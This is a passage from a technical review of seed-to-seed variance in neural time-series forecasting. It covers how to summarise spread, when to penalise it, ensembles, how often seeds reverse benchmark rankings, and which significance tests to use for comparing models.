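The range uses only the two most extreme runs, so it tends to grow with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs, 3.1 with 10 and 5.0 with 100. Ranges from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable. The standard deviation uses every run and doesn't grow with the number of runs, but it counts unusually good runs the same as unusually bad ones.

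Skewness shows whether the outlying runs tend to have high or low errors. It is the average of $((x_i-\bar{x})/s)^3$ and is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high errors. On ETTh2 at 336 steps, NLinear had a skewness of 8.4, with a mean of 0.4277, a standard deviation of 0.0062 and a range of 0.0608. If 99 runs had the same error and one had an error higher by $D$, the standard deviation would be $D/\sqrt{100}$. For $D=0.0608$ that is 0.0061, so a single failed run could account for nearly all of NLinear's spread.

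iTransformer had a mean of 0.4328 on the same task and a standard deviation of 0.0012. The normal formula gives NLinear a 79% chance of winning a comparison of one run each. If one failed run causes most of the spread, the true chance is probably well over 90%. But that failed run would have an error of about 0.49, some 12% worse than iTransformer's average.

A percentile can miss such a failure. The 95th percentile of 100 runs depends on roughly the fifth-worst run, however bad the worst one is. The average of the worst 5% of runs, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), includes the worst run. The failed run raises NLinear's average over its five worst runs by about 0.012, to at least 0.439, compared with about 0.435 for iTransformer. Coakley and Gundersen rejected CVaR because it doesn't allow comparisons between tasks scored in different ways, but that objection doesn't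 apply to two models scored the same way on the same test period.

Turan and colleagues show how the choice of summary changes a decision. They compared two classical methods, a quadratic classifier and logistic regression, on one classification problem. The quadratic classifier had higher average accuracy with more than about 100 training examples. It needed about 200 to have the higher 5th percentile of accuracy, which a cautious user might prefer as a summary, and only about 80 to have the higher 90th percentile.

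Percentiles and tail averages need many runs. Five runs are too few to sensibly estimate the 95th percentile without assuming a shape for the distribution, and the estimate then depends mostly on that assumption. In another example from Turan and colleagues, a small neural network was cross-validated 1,000 times, and the distribution of its accuracy had two separate peaks, one of them below 0.5. A researcher with only a handful of repetitions could easily miss one.

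### Using a single run

Someone who trains a network once and uses it gets one draw from the distribution of scores. If the harm from errors is proportional to the score, the expected harm depends on the mean score and not on the spread. In the ETTh1 example, TSMixer would then have lower expected harm than NLinear, and it would also have the lower error in about 64% of single-run comparisons between the two.

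Spread starts to matter when cost rises faster than the error. If it rises with the square of the score, the expected cost is

$$E[x^2]=\mu^2+\sigma^2$$

For TSMixer and NLinear, the $\mu^2$ terms differ by about 0.00024 and the $\sigma^2$ terms by about 0.0000006. The first difference is nearly 400 times as large, so TSMixer remains the better choice. When the run-to-run standard deviation is a small percentage of the mean, a smoothly rising penalty will hardly ever justify choosing the model with the worse mean.

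A user with a hard limit on error should estimate each model's chance of exceeding that limit instead of looking at the standard deviation. If a contract imposes a penalty for an MAE above 0.3930, about 8% of TSMixer runs would exceed the limit and practically no NLinear runs would, so NLinear is safer. If the limit were 0.3920, about 45% of TSMixer runs would exceed it, compared with roughly 90% of NLinear runs. NLinear's consistency would then be a disadvantage, because it would keep most runs above the limit.

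### Retraining often

Frequent retraining is a reason to favour the lower mean, because a company that retrains often uses many runs in a year, and good and bad luck largely cancel out. If the gap between TSMixer and NLinear stayed the same on new data, TSMixer would have the lower average error in about 90% of years with monthly retraining and in more than 99% with weekly retraining.

But retraining can also change forecasts sharply. If a shop forecasts sales of 100 units for a given week and a newly trained network changes that to 130, the shop may have to change its orders even if both networks are equally accurate on average. Zanotti (2025), in *On the stability of global forecasting models*, measured how much forecasts for the same date change from one forecast origin to the next, using 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. These changes reflect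 new data as well as randomness in training, so they aren't a measure of run-to-run variance.

On the weekly data, a multilayer perceptron had the lowest error of any single model, 1.543 on a scaled version of RMSE, but its forecasts changed by 46% on average. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, had an error of 1.890 and an average change of 15%. A shop that has to place orders early might reasonably prefer XGBoost. Linear regression had the most stable forecasts, with a change of 8.5%, but its error of 6.549 was too high for that stability to justify using it.

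Zanotti also found that retraining less often left the stability of most models' point forecasts unchanged or improved it. In an earlier study of the same kind of model, less frequent retraining didn't harm accuracy either. Where that holds, the simplest way to avoid jumps is to keep the same trained network longer, which also saves computing time. But an unlucky run also stays in use longer, so checking each new run becomes more important.

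### Picking a run on validation data

Someone who trains several networks and keeps the one with the lowest validation error can benefit from a wide spread. The size of the benefit follows from the previous section's formula, $\mu-\rho\,c_N\sigma$. If the correlation $\rho$ between validation and test scores were 0.8 in the ETTh1 example, the TSMixer run chosen from ten would have an expected test error of 0.3909, and the NLinear run chosen the same way would have 0.3920. TSMixer's lead would grow from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With a correlation of 0.1, the lead would barely change.

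The value of picking the best run therefore depends on whether good runs stay good on new data. Jordan found almost no such persistence for image classifiers trained to the end, but names two exceptions: when training is unstable, and when the test data differ from the training data. The large version of BERT, a language model, is an example of the first. When researchers fine-tune it repeatedly, some runs stay better than others on new data, so picking the best makes sense. With the smaller base version, picking the best mostly selects a run that was lucky on the validation examples.

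*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports another exception. It scores classifiers using proofs that small changes to an input can't change the classifier's answer. Across seeds, the correlation between scores on two sets of test data was 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another, compared with 0.03 in Jordan's work on ordinary accuracy. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points over ten seeds.

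Both of Jordan's exceptions can occur in forecasting. A changing world can make real differences between runs larger, but it can also mean that the best run in the validation year isn't the best in the test year. Researchers have to measure the correlation between validation and test scores for each problem, which takes no extra training if they already have both scores for several runs.

Validation data are more reliable for rejecting failed runs than for identifying the best one. A run with an error 14% above the others, like the suspected failure of NLinear on ETTh2, would very probably stand out in validation too. If failures are independent and affect 1% of runs, the chance that two runs both fail is 1 in 10,000. A user who can train a second network and compare the two on validation data therefore has little reason to reject a model because it occasionally fails. The same applies to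 the stock-index RNN with 150 units if one or two failed runs caused its large spread.

### Averaging runs in an ensemble

In an ensemble, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Let $e_i$ be the error of run $i$ at one time step, $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of these errors, $\rho_e$ the correlation between the errors of two runs, and $M$ the number of runs. The variance of the ensemble's error is

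$$\text{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}e_i\Big)=\rho_e\,\sigma_e^2+\frac{1-\rho_e}{M}\,\sigma_e^2$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the average of correlated scores, but it describes the errors of individual forecasts. The first term is the error that all runs share, for example because none of them could foresee a heatwave. More runs don't reduce it. The second term comes from differences between runs and shrinks as $M$ grows. If the errors average about zero, the ensemble's RMSE is lower than that of a single run by these percentages:

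| Correlation between errors | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 0.6 | 11% | 18% | 20% | 23% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. Results from real studies span nearly the whole table. In the Portuguese load study, combining 30 N-BEATS networks reduced MAPE by 22%, which suggests a correlation of around 0.6, although this estimate is rough because the team took the median of the forecasts and measured percentage errors. In the stock-index study, averaging ten RNNs reduced RMSE by only 0.5%, which implies a correlation of about 0.99. Nearly all of the error in a share-price forecast comes from news that no network could have known.

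The standard deviation of the scores is not enough to predict the gain from ensembling. The N-BEATS runs had a standard deviation of only 0.13 points, but the ensemble improved on their average by 0.53 points. Two runs can be wrong at different hours and still have almost the same average error over a year. A user who plans to build an ensemble should therefore compare ensembles, because the model with the best single runs may not produce the best ensemble.

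Suppose model A has an RMSE of 10.0 and a correlation of 0.95 between the errors of different runs, while model B has an RMSE of 10.3 and a correlation of 0.8. An ensemble of ten runs would have an RMSE of about 9.8 for A and 9.3 for B. A single run of B is less accurate, but averaging removes more of B's error because more of it differs between runs.

Ensembles can also combine different kinds of models. On the weekly sales data, Zanotti averaged the two, three, four or five most accurate models. The average of the best two had the lowest error, 1.472, but its forecasts changed by 50% from one origin to the next. Averaging four reduced the change to 17% and raised the error only to 1.524. Zanotti attributes the improvement to combining neural networks with other kinds of models, so variety probably mattered more than the number of models.

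### When to penalise spread

A simple way to include spread in the choice is to rank models by

$$\bar{x}+\lambda s$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For normal scores this is the same as ranking by a percentile, and $\lambda=1$ corresponds to the 84th. In the ETTh1 example, NLinear comes out ahead for any $\lambda$ above 0.47. There is no correct value of $\lambda$ independent of the use, so a ranking of this kind needs a reason for the value it uses.

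The case for a penalty is strongest when a user gets one run, can't check it before relying on it, and would suffer badly from a poor one. Coakley and Gundersen emphasise medicine, finance and autonomous systems for this reason. A low spread also reduces the number of runs researchers need. The number required to estimate a mean with a given precision is proportional to the variance, so TSMixer would need about 25 times as many runs as NLinear in the ETTh1 example. Someone trying to reproduce a published result is also more likely to succeed with a consistent model.

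Averaging the forecasts of several runs can remove the effect of training luck, but it can't correct a worse mean. An ensemble of five runs removes 80% of the squared error due to differences between runs. It also requires five times as much computing, both for training and for each forecast. That is trivial for a small network like TSMixer, which has about 40,000 parameters on ETTh1, but may be too much for a very large model or one that must produce forecasts within milliseconds.

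Penalizing a model for its spread seems unnecessary in most forecasting work, because users can usually train a small network more than once, and validation catches the worst failures. A penalty makes sense in the remaining cases, such as a large model that a team can train only once. Even then, if enough runs are available, the average error of the worst 5% of runs is a better basis for the penalty than the standard deviation, because it ignores variation among the good runs.

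A low spread has no value by itself, since a naive forecast gives the same result on every run, however inaccurate it is. On the traffic data at 720 steps, NLinear had a narrower range than TSMixer (0.0030 against 0.0137) but a higher mean error (0.3870 against 0.3459), and TSMixer's worst run was better than NLinear's best. The same is true in 10 of the 17 combinations in which the lowest mean and the narrowest range belong to different models. In those ten, even a very risk-averse user would have no reason to choose the more consistent model.

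### Training methods meant to reduce spread

Another approach is to change the training so that runs differ less. Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to be Reproducible*, a team that includes Coakley and Gundersen, added two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda_s\,|L-L_{\text{prev}}|+\lambda_v V$$

Here $L$ is the usual training error and $L_{\text{prev}}$ is its value in the previous epoch, so the first penalty discourages sudden changes during training. $V$ is the variance of the network's outputs across examples of the same class in a batch. This definition suits classification, but the paper applies the penalty to forecasting without explaining what replaces the classes.

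The researchers tested the method with 20 seeds. On ETTh1, it changed the run-to-run standard deviation of MAE as follows:

| Model | Steps ahead | Usual training | With penalties | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLinear | 192 | 0.0023 | 0.0021 | −9% |
| NLinear | 336 | 0.0018 | 0.0013 | −28% |
| NLinear | 720 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | −25% |
| Autoformer | 192 | 0.0151 | 0.0150 | −1% |
| Autoformer | 336 | 0.0146 | 0.0137 | −6% |
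| iTransformer | 192 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 | +20% |
| iTransformer | 336 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | +4% |
| iTransformer | 720 | 0.0044 | 0.0040 | −9% |

These changes are too small to establish an effect. A standard deviation estimated from 20 normally distributed scores has a standard error of about 16% of its value, so the ratio of two such estimates is uncertain by about 23%. Even the 28% reduction could easily be due to chance. Rounding adds to the doubt for NLinear at 720 steps, where the unrounded reduction could be anywhere from zero to 44%. The forecasting results also leave out the mean errors, so they don't show whether accuracy suffered.

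The effects on images were larger. For one small network, the standard deviation of accuracy fell by 77%, from 0.30 to 0.07 percentage points, while mean accuracy stayed almost the same. With a larger network on the same images, the standard deviation rose by about 15%, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They describe scoring candidate values of $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_v$ by test accuracy over several seeds, and the image datasets had no separate validation set, so the reported reductions may be somewhat overstated.

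Choosing the right training length had a much bigger effect than the penalties in the experiments on ETTh1. NLinear's range fell from 0.0191 after one epoch to 0.0008 after ten, and its mean error also fell. Averaging the scores of two independent runs lowers the standard deviation by 29% compared with a single run, slightly more than the largest reduction the penalties achieved in forecasting, and requires no tuning.

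## How often seeds change rankings in forecasting benchmarks

How much run-to-run variance matters in practice depends on how often a new seed would change the order of models in a real benchmark. The published evidence seems to conflict. One study found more variation between seeds than between two well-known models, while in a benchmark of 918 runs, the seed accounted for at most 0.04% of the variation in scores.

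### Two models on exchange-rate data

In *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies*, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) trained forecasting and image models many times and concluded that comparisons of such models easily lead to wrong conclusions. One case compared N-BEATS with DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a probability distribution, on exchange rates. According to Coakley and Gundersen's summary, a single model's scores varied more between seeds than the two models' scores differed from each other.

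How often this would reverse the ranking depends on the measure of variation. If the gap between the models is smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation, comparing one run of each gives the right order less than 76% of the time. But if the gap is only smaller than the range of 100 runs, for example, the gap could be almost five standard deviations, and a single comparison would almost never give the wrong order.

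Close scores are also likely on exchange-rate data. In *Time series benchmarks are broken*, Ross plots one series from a popular exchange-rate dataset next to a simulated random walk with the same mean and variance, and the two look extremely similar. On such data, good models have errors close to that of the naive forecast, so chance can decide their order. The N-BEATS and DeepAR result shows that this kind of data calls for caution, but its rate of reversals isn't typical.

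In the later experiments by Coakley and Gundersen, TSMixer and NLinear at their best training lengths were nearly tied on ETTh1 at 96 steps. But on ETTm1 at 720 steps, the gap between their means was about eight times the larger of their standard deviations.

### The 918-run financial benchmark

*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (Saidd, 2026) makes the strongest claim that seeds don't matter. It compares nine networks on hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four stock indices, forecasting 4 and 24 hours ahead. Each network was trained with three seeds for every asset and horizon, for a total of 648 runs. Another 270 runs were tuning trials, all with seed 42.

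Saidd tuned each network with five trials per horizon on one asset in each class (Bitcoin, EUR/USD and the Dow Jones index) and used the chosen settings for the whole class. ModernTCN, a convolutional network that finds patterns by sliding filters along the series, had the lowest average RMSE on 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon. PatchTST had the lowest on three, as did N-HiTS, a network that combines forecasts made at several time resolutions.

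Saidd then split the variation in RMSE into shares for the network, the seed and a residual:

| Scores included | Network | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw RMSE | 99.90% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Standardised within each asset and horizon | 48.32% | 0.04% | 51.64% |
| Standardised, without the LSTM | 68.33% | 0.02% | 31.66% |

From the tiny seed shares, Saidd concludes that the rankings are stable and that three seeds are enough.

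### What the seed share leaves out

The calculation treats the seed as a main effect, meaning a shift that all networks share. For $M$ networks on one task, with $\bar{x}_s$ for the average score of all networks under seed $s$ and $\bar{x}$ for the overall average, the seed's sum of squares is

$$SS_{\text{seed}}=M\sum_s(\bar{x}_s-\bar{x})^2$$

This is large only if some seeds are good or bad for every network at once. There is little reason to expect that, because seed 123 produces unrelated starting weights in an LSTM and a transformer. Two invented models show what the calculation misses:

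| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Model B** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both seeds average 2, so the seed share is zero, even though changing the seed changes every score by 2 and reverses the ranking. All of the variation is counted in the residual.

If run-to-run noise is independent and nine networks each have the same number of runs on one task, the seed share contains on average a ninth of that noise, and the rest goes into the residual. When all 24 tasks are pooled, the seed share contains on average 1/216 of the noise. A seed share of 0.04% would then be consistent with run-to-run noise of around 9% of the total variation, although three seed averages are far too few to estimate this well.

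Saidd also gives shares for single assets, which are more useful because the residual there doesn't include differences between assets. These are the results for forecasts 4 hours ahead, with the residual calculated by subtraction:

| Asset | Network | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 99.75% | 0.02% | 0.23% |
| EUR/USD | 97.44% | 0.35% | 2.21% |
| Dow Jones | 99.08% | 0.01% | 0.91% |

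The run-to-run share, the sum of the last two columns, is 0.25%, 2.56% and 0.92%. It is about seven times the seed share for EUR/USD and more than 50 times the seed share for the Dow Jones.

Saidd's F-statistics support this reading. An F-statistic divides the variation between networks by the noise, after adjusting each for the number of independent comparisons. For Bitcoin, using the residual as noise gives (99.75 / 8) / (0.23 / 16), or about 867, which is close to the published 873.9. The same calculation for the other two assets matches the published values to within 1%.

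The raw share of 99.90% is also inconsistent with Saidd's description of it as pooled over all assets. Pooling would put the large differences in price level between assets into the residual. The LSTM's average errors on Bitcoin, 8,029.9 and 10,878.7, are alone enough to limit the networks' share of the pooled variation to about 17%. The published shares look more like those of a single asset at one horizon. For Bitcoin at 24 hours, for example, the network's share is 99.86%.

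### How one bad model inflates the network share

Even if the noise share of 0.25% is measured correctly, it is a poor guide to how much noise matters among the best models, because it depends on how bad the worst one is. On Bitcoin at 4 hours, the LSTM's RMSE was 8,029.9, while those of the other eight networks were between 731 and 1,285. Leaving out the LSTM would shrink the sum of squares between networks by more than 99%. Run-to-run noise would then account for up to 31% of the remaining variation, but almost none of it if the LSTM had produced nearly all the noise.

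The two best networks on this task, PatchTST and ModernTCN, had RMSEs of 731.05 and 731.63, a gap of 0.58, or 0.08%. The published shares imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 140 when all nine networks are pooled. This is not a reliable estimate for the top two, because the LSTM alone could account for it with a standard deviation of about 420, only 5% of its own error, and Saidd reports that the more accurate networks also varied less between seeds.

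The benchmark's tables give averages over three seeds without standard deviations, so they don't show whether 0.58 is large or small compared with the spread between runs of these two networks. The score for each seed is in an online repository. In other published results, TSMixer's standard deviation on ETTm1 at 720 steps was about 0.3% of its mean error. If PatchTST and ModernTCN varied by the same percentage, one run of each would put them in the right order 57% of the time, and averages of three runs would do so 63% of the time. Three-run averages would reach 95% only if both standard deviations were below about 0.06% of the error. NLinear was roughly that stable in its best cases, but most of the other networks with published spreads weren't.

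### Why ModernTCN's overall lead is more convincing

ModernTCN's lead over PatchTST across the whole benchmark is better supported than their order on any one task. ModernTCN beat PatchTST on at least 18 of the 24 tasks. If the two were equally good and each task's winner were decided independently by chance, ModernTCN would win 18 or more about 1% of the time. Each task had its own training runs, but the random variation between runs may not have been fully independent across tasks, because all tasks used the same three seed numbers.

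The networks were also trained separately for each horizon. Across the 12 assets, the rank correlation between the 4-hour and 24-hour results ranged from 0.68 to 1.00, where 1 means the same order. On EUR/USD, all nine networks ranked in the same order at both horizons. Most changes in rank were between networks with similar scores. On Bitcoin, for example, PatchTST and ModernTCN swapped places, with 24-hour errors of 1,619.1 and 1,617.4. A Diebold–Mariano test found no significant difference between them at 24 hours (p = 0.453).

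Tuning is a bigger concern than seeds. A single five-trial search chose each network's settings for four assets at one horizon, so an unlucky search could worsen a network's results on four of the 24 tasks. Rerunning the final training with new seeds can't reveal this. Saidd acknowledges that more trials could change the middle of the ranking.

### Stable leaders under sensor faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* provides a more direct check because it examines which method leads under each seed. It compares seven forecasting methods on air-quality, wind-turbine, electricity-transformer and road-traffic data. The researchers corrupt the past values given to the methods with eight simulated faults, such as drifting sensors and missing readings. They score each method by its error on clean data, its error under the worst fault, and how much that fault worsens the error.

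In all 12 combinations of four datasets and three measures, the same method ranked first across three training seeds, although the rankings below first place and the sizes of the differences varied. Retraining could change the scores of only five of the seven methods, because the other two, the seasonal naive forecast and the pretrained model Chronos-2, served as fixed references.

All twelve leaders kept their place, which is good evidence against frequent reversals at the top but doesn't rule out occasional ones. If each leader was tested with two further seeds, there were 24 chances for a reversal and none happened. If those chances were independent, a reversal rate of up to about 12% would still be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. The choice of measure mattered more than the seed in this benchmark, since the ranking on clean data could differ from the ranking under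 faults.

### The CoRE results over ten seeds

Another benchmark reports standard deviations for individual tasks. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng, 2026) introduces CoRE, a small network (an adapter) that corrects a trained model's forecasts and keeps learning as the true values arrive. CoRE was tested on all 168 combinations of seven forecasting models, six datasets and four horizons, using ten seeds. Its mean squared error was on average 10.57% lower than that of COSA, an earlier adapter that it builds on.

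The largest standard deviation of CoRE's error was 0.0130. Deng and colleagues call the variation small relative to the average differences in performance. That is true of the averages, but individual combinations range from a near tie to a very clear result:

| Model, dataset and steps ahead | COSA | CoRE | CoRE's SD | Gap / SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer, ETTh2, 96 | **0.3747** | 0.3760 | 0.0122 | 0.1 |
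| iTransformer, ETTm1, 96 | 0.3799 | **0.3776** | 0.0034 | 0.7 |
| Linear regression, ETTm1, 192 | 0.4730 | **0.4235** | 0.0130 | 3.8 |
| iTransformer, exchange rates, 720 | 0.2228 | **0.1957** | 0.0036 | 7.5 |
| DLinear, weather, 720 | 0.2231 | **0.1777** | 0.0014 | 32 |

The result with the largest standard deviation is still fairly clear, because the gap there is also large. In the exchange-rate row, iTransformer's error without an adapter was 0.9137, so both adapters made a far larger difference than any seed. The choice of seed therefore doesn't determine every comparison on exchange-rate data.

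The table uses CoRE's standard deviation for both adapters because Deng and colleagues don't publish one for COSA. Every run used the same trained copies of the underlying forecasting models, so the ten seeds affected only the adapter. Retraining the forecasting models could add more variation.

Averages over many tasks are less sensitive to seeds than results on single tasks. In one experiment on 72 combinations, CoRE had an average error of 0.2754, compared with 0.2769 for a simpler version that applies its corrections at a fixed strength. The typical standard deviation on a single combination was about 0.004, more than twice the gap. If seed effects are independent between combinations, the average over all 72 has a standard deviation of only about 0.0005 for one seed, so the gap is about three standard deviations even before averaging over ten seeds.

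### Datasets and settings can matter more than seeds

Running more seeds on the same datasets doesn't show whether other datasets would favour another model. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses "cherry-picking" for any selection, deliberate or random, of a few datasets that may not be representative. A researcher can therefore produce a misleading ranking without meaning to.

Saidd's results show how much the choice of assets can affect model rankings. ModernTCN won 15 of the 16 tasks on currencies and stock indices but only three of the eight on cryptocurrencies, where N-HiTS also won three and PatchTST won two. A study of only Ethereum and Cardano would have ranked N-HiTS first, with wins in three of the four tasks.

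A researcher who used only three of the 12 assets could have chosen them in 220 ways. With forecasts 4 hours ahead, ModernTCN would have had the most wins in 168 of these subsets, three networks would have tied with one win each in 32, and N-HiTS or PatchTST would have come first in the remaining 20 (about 9%). All of these rankings use the same trained networks, so none of the differences between them come from the seed.

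The way researchers combine results across datasets can matter just as much. N-HiTS ties for the most wins on cryptocurrencies but has the sixth-lowest average RMSE, 352.91 compared with 314.66 for ModernTCN. N-HiTS did badly on Bitcoin at 4 hours, and Bitcoin dominates an average of raw errors because its price is by far the highest of the four.

A fixed input length, meaning the amount of past data a model receives, can also favour one model. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025) found that failing to tune it for each task can reverse rankings, especially between models that treat each series separately and models that combine them. With tuning, PatchTST and similar models that treat series separately returned to the top. *Position* (2025), which argues that long-term forecasting has no champions, describes a benchmark called BasicTS+ that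 allows for this by trying four input lengths and reporting each model's best result.

These effects aren't measured on the same scale as seed variance, so they don't prove that dataset choice always matters more. But they are systematic, so repeated training on the same unrepresentative datasets won't average them out as it eventually would a lucky seed.

### The gap divided by the spread

The studies that find unstable rankings and those that find stable ones are compatible once each gap is compared with the spread of the models involved. For two models with mean errors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and run-to-run standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the ratio is

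$$r=\frac{|\mu_B-\mu_A|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/2}}$$

By the earlier single-run formula, comparing one run of each model gives the right order 53% of the time when the ratio is 0.1, 76% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 3.

The same gap in error between two models can be small relative to seed variation on one dataset and large on another. In the five-seed experiment in *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers*, the standard deviation of the mean squared error at 720 steps was 0.013 on ETTh1 and at most 0.001 on weather data. A rival model with the same spread and an error 0.01 lower would be ahead by about 0.8 standard deviations on ETTh1 and around 10 or more on the weather data.

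The ratio has to be calculated for neighbours in the ranking, because they are the likeliest to swap. Two studies with full sets of means and standard deviations give opposite results:

| Study | Models | Pairs of neighbours | Range of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitaula and Opitz, stock index | 24 sizes of LSTM and RNN | 23 | 0.02 to 0.7 |
| Coakley and Gundersen, ETTm1 at 720 steps | TSMixer, NLinear, iTransformer, Autoformer | 3 | 5 to 11 |

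In the stock-index study, one run of each network would put any two neighbours in the ranking in the right order at most 68% of the time. Training all 24 networks once more would almost certainly change their exact order. On ETTm1, a new run of each model would almost never change the order. The first study compares many versions of two similar networks on a series that is hard to predict, while the second compares four quite different designs. How often rankings reverse therefore depends heavily on which models a benchmark includes. Adding a very weak model makes the seed look less important but doesn't make the top models easier to tell apart.

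Many papers repeat training only for their final model, but readers can sometimes use its spread to judge the other comparisons. *TinyCast* reports three training runs of its released model, which span 0.0009 on one error score, and a single run of every other version, with seed 42. The range of three normally distributed scores averages about 1.7 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is probably near 0.0005. If the other versions vary equally, a difference below about 0.0015 between two single runs could easily be due to chance. This threshold is rough because three runs can badly underestimate the spread, especially if a model occasionally fails to train.

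## Testing a difference and choosing the number of runs

If one model has a lower average error than another over several runs, it may really be better, or the gap may be due to chance. A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

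The right test depends on whether the claim is about two trained networks or two kinds of network. Trained networks have fixed weights, so the only uncertainty in comparing them is whether the result would hold in another test period. Comparing kinds of network means comparing training procedures, so random variation between training runs also matters.

### Comparing two trained models

The Diebold–Mariano test suits the claim about trained models. It needs only their forecasts and the true values. With $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ for the two models' errors at time $t$, it takes the difference between their squares:

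$$d_t=e_{1,t}^2-e_{2,t}^2$$

For $n$ forecasts made $h$ steps ahead, the test statistic is the average difference $\bar{d}$ divided by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\big(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\big)/n}}$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of ideal forecasts are dependent over at most $h-1$ steps (*Forecaster's Dilemma*, 2015). *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) also applies a common correction for short test periods. For 60 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, this correction would shrink the statistic by 19%.

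Sitaula and Opitz's RNN ensemble had a squared error that was 58.5 higher on average than the naive forecast's. The test statistic was only 1.15, so the standard error of the mean difference was about 51.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that when forecasts reach several steps ahead and the test period is short, the estimated variance under the square root in the test statistic is often negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Strong dependence between errors can also stop the test from detecting that a naive benchmark is less accurate than a simple statistical model, according to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024).

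The formula has no term for the seed. Suppose a researcher trains one configuration with seeds 42 and 43. The two networks make different forecasts, and over a long enough test period the test will probably find one of them significantly better. That result is correct for those two networks, but it can't show that one configuration is better than another, because both networks have the same configuration. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the test wasn't originally intended for comparing models, although many researchers use it that way.

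Giacomini and White later showed that the test can also compare forecasting methods when the uncertainty from fitting the models doesn't vanish as data accumulate. If researchers retrain a network with a new seed at every forecast origin, the effect of the seed varies from one difference to the next, so the test can account for it. If they train the network once, the same seed affects every difference, and they can't detect its effect from those differences alone.

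### Comparing two training procedures

A claim about training procedures needs repeated runs, with each run counting as one observation. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) warns against pseudoreplication, or counting related measurements as if they were independent, and gives the example of a single simulation run with a million data packets, which still counts as one run. Likewise, thirty networks tested on 966 days provide 30 observations of a training procedure, not 28,980.

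Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, audited comparisons between language-processing programs that extract relationships from documents. One of their three main comparisons, on a Chinese dataset, used three training runs. They averaged the three results and resampled the documents, which gave a difference of 0.015 and a p-value of 0.011. But the differences in the individual runs were 0.031, 0.031 and −0.017, and a t-test on those three values gives a p-value of about 0.45. The average difference was clear for those three runs, but another three could easily have given a different answer, so Lu and colleagues call the result preliminary.

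Repeated runs usually share one test period. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that tests on run scores then measure the difference between two methods on that test set. If the test set happens to favour one method, it does so in every run, so the run-to-run standard deviation doesn't reflect this advantage and more runs don't reduce it.

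### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test compares the average scores of two groups of runs. With $\bar{x}$ for a model's average score, $s$ for its standard deviation over $n$ runs and $v=s^2/n$ for its squared standard error, the statistic and its degrees of freedom are

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}\qquad \nu=\frac{(v_A+v_B)^2}{v_A^2/(n_A-1)+v_B^2/(n_B-1)}$$

With fewer degrees of freedom, the estimate of the spread is less certain, so the gap has to be larger to count as significant. Welch's t-test is a better default than Student's for networks that may differ in stability, because Student's assumes that both models have the same standard deviation.

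These are the results for two pairs of networks from the stock-index study, with 30 runs each:

| Networks | Gap in mean RMSE | $t$ | $\nu$ | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM 30 vs LSTM 10 | 0.42 | 3.04 | 57 | 0.004 | 0.14 to 0.70 |
| RNN 200 vs RNN 50 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 34 | 0.83 | −0.95 to 1.17 |

The LSTM with 30 units is very probably better than the one with 10 on this test period. The RNN comparison does not show which model is better.

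Welch's test assumes that runs are independent and that their averages are roughly normal. Individual scores often aren't normal, but averages of 30 runs usually come close unless a few failed runs dominate. In small samples, one failed run can hide an otherwise consistent difference. For example, five runs of model A might have errors of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54, and five runs of model B errors of 55, 56, 57, 58 and 90. Every run of A has a lower error than every run of B, but the test gives a p-value of about 0.17 because the failed run, with an error of 90, raises B's standard deviation to 15.

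### Rank tests and bootstrap intervals

The Mann–Whitney test replaces the scores with their ranks, so the size of a failure doesn't matter. It compares every run of A with every run of B and counts the pairs in which A has the better score. In the example, A has the better score in all 25 pairs. If both models had the same distribution of scores, all 252 possible orderings would be equally likely. Only 2 of them are this one-sided, one in each direction, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

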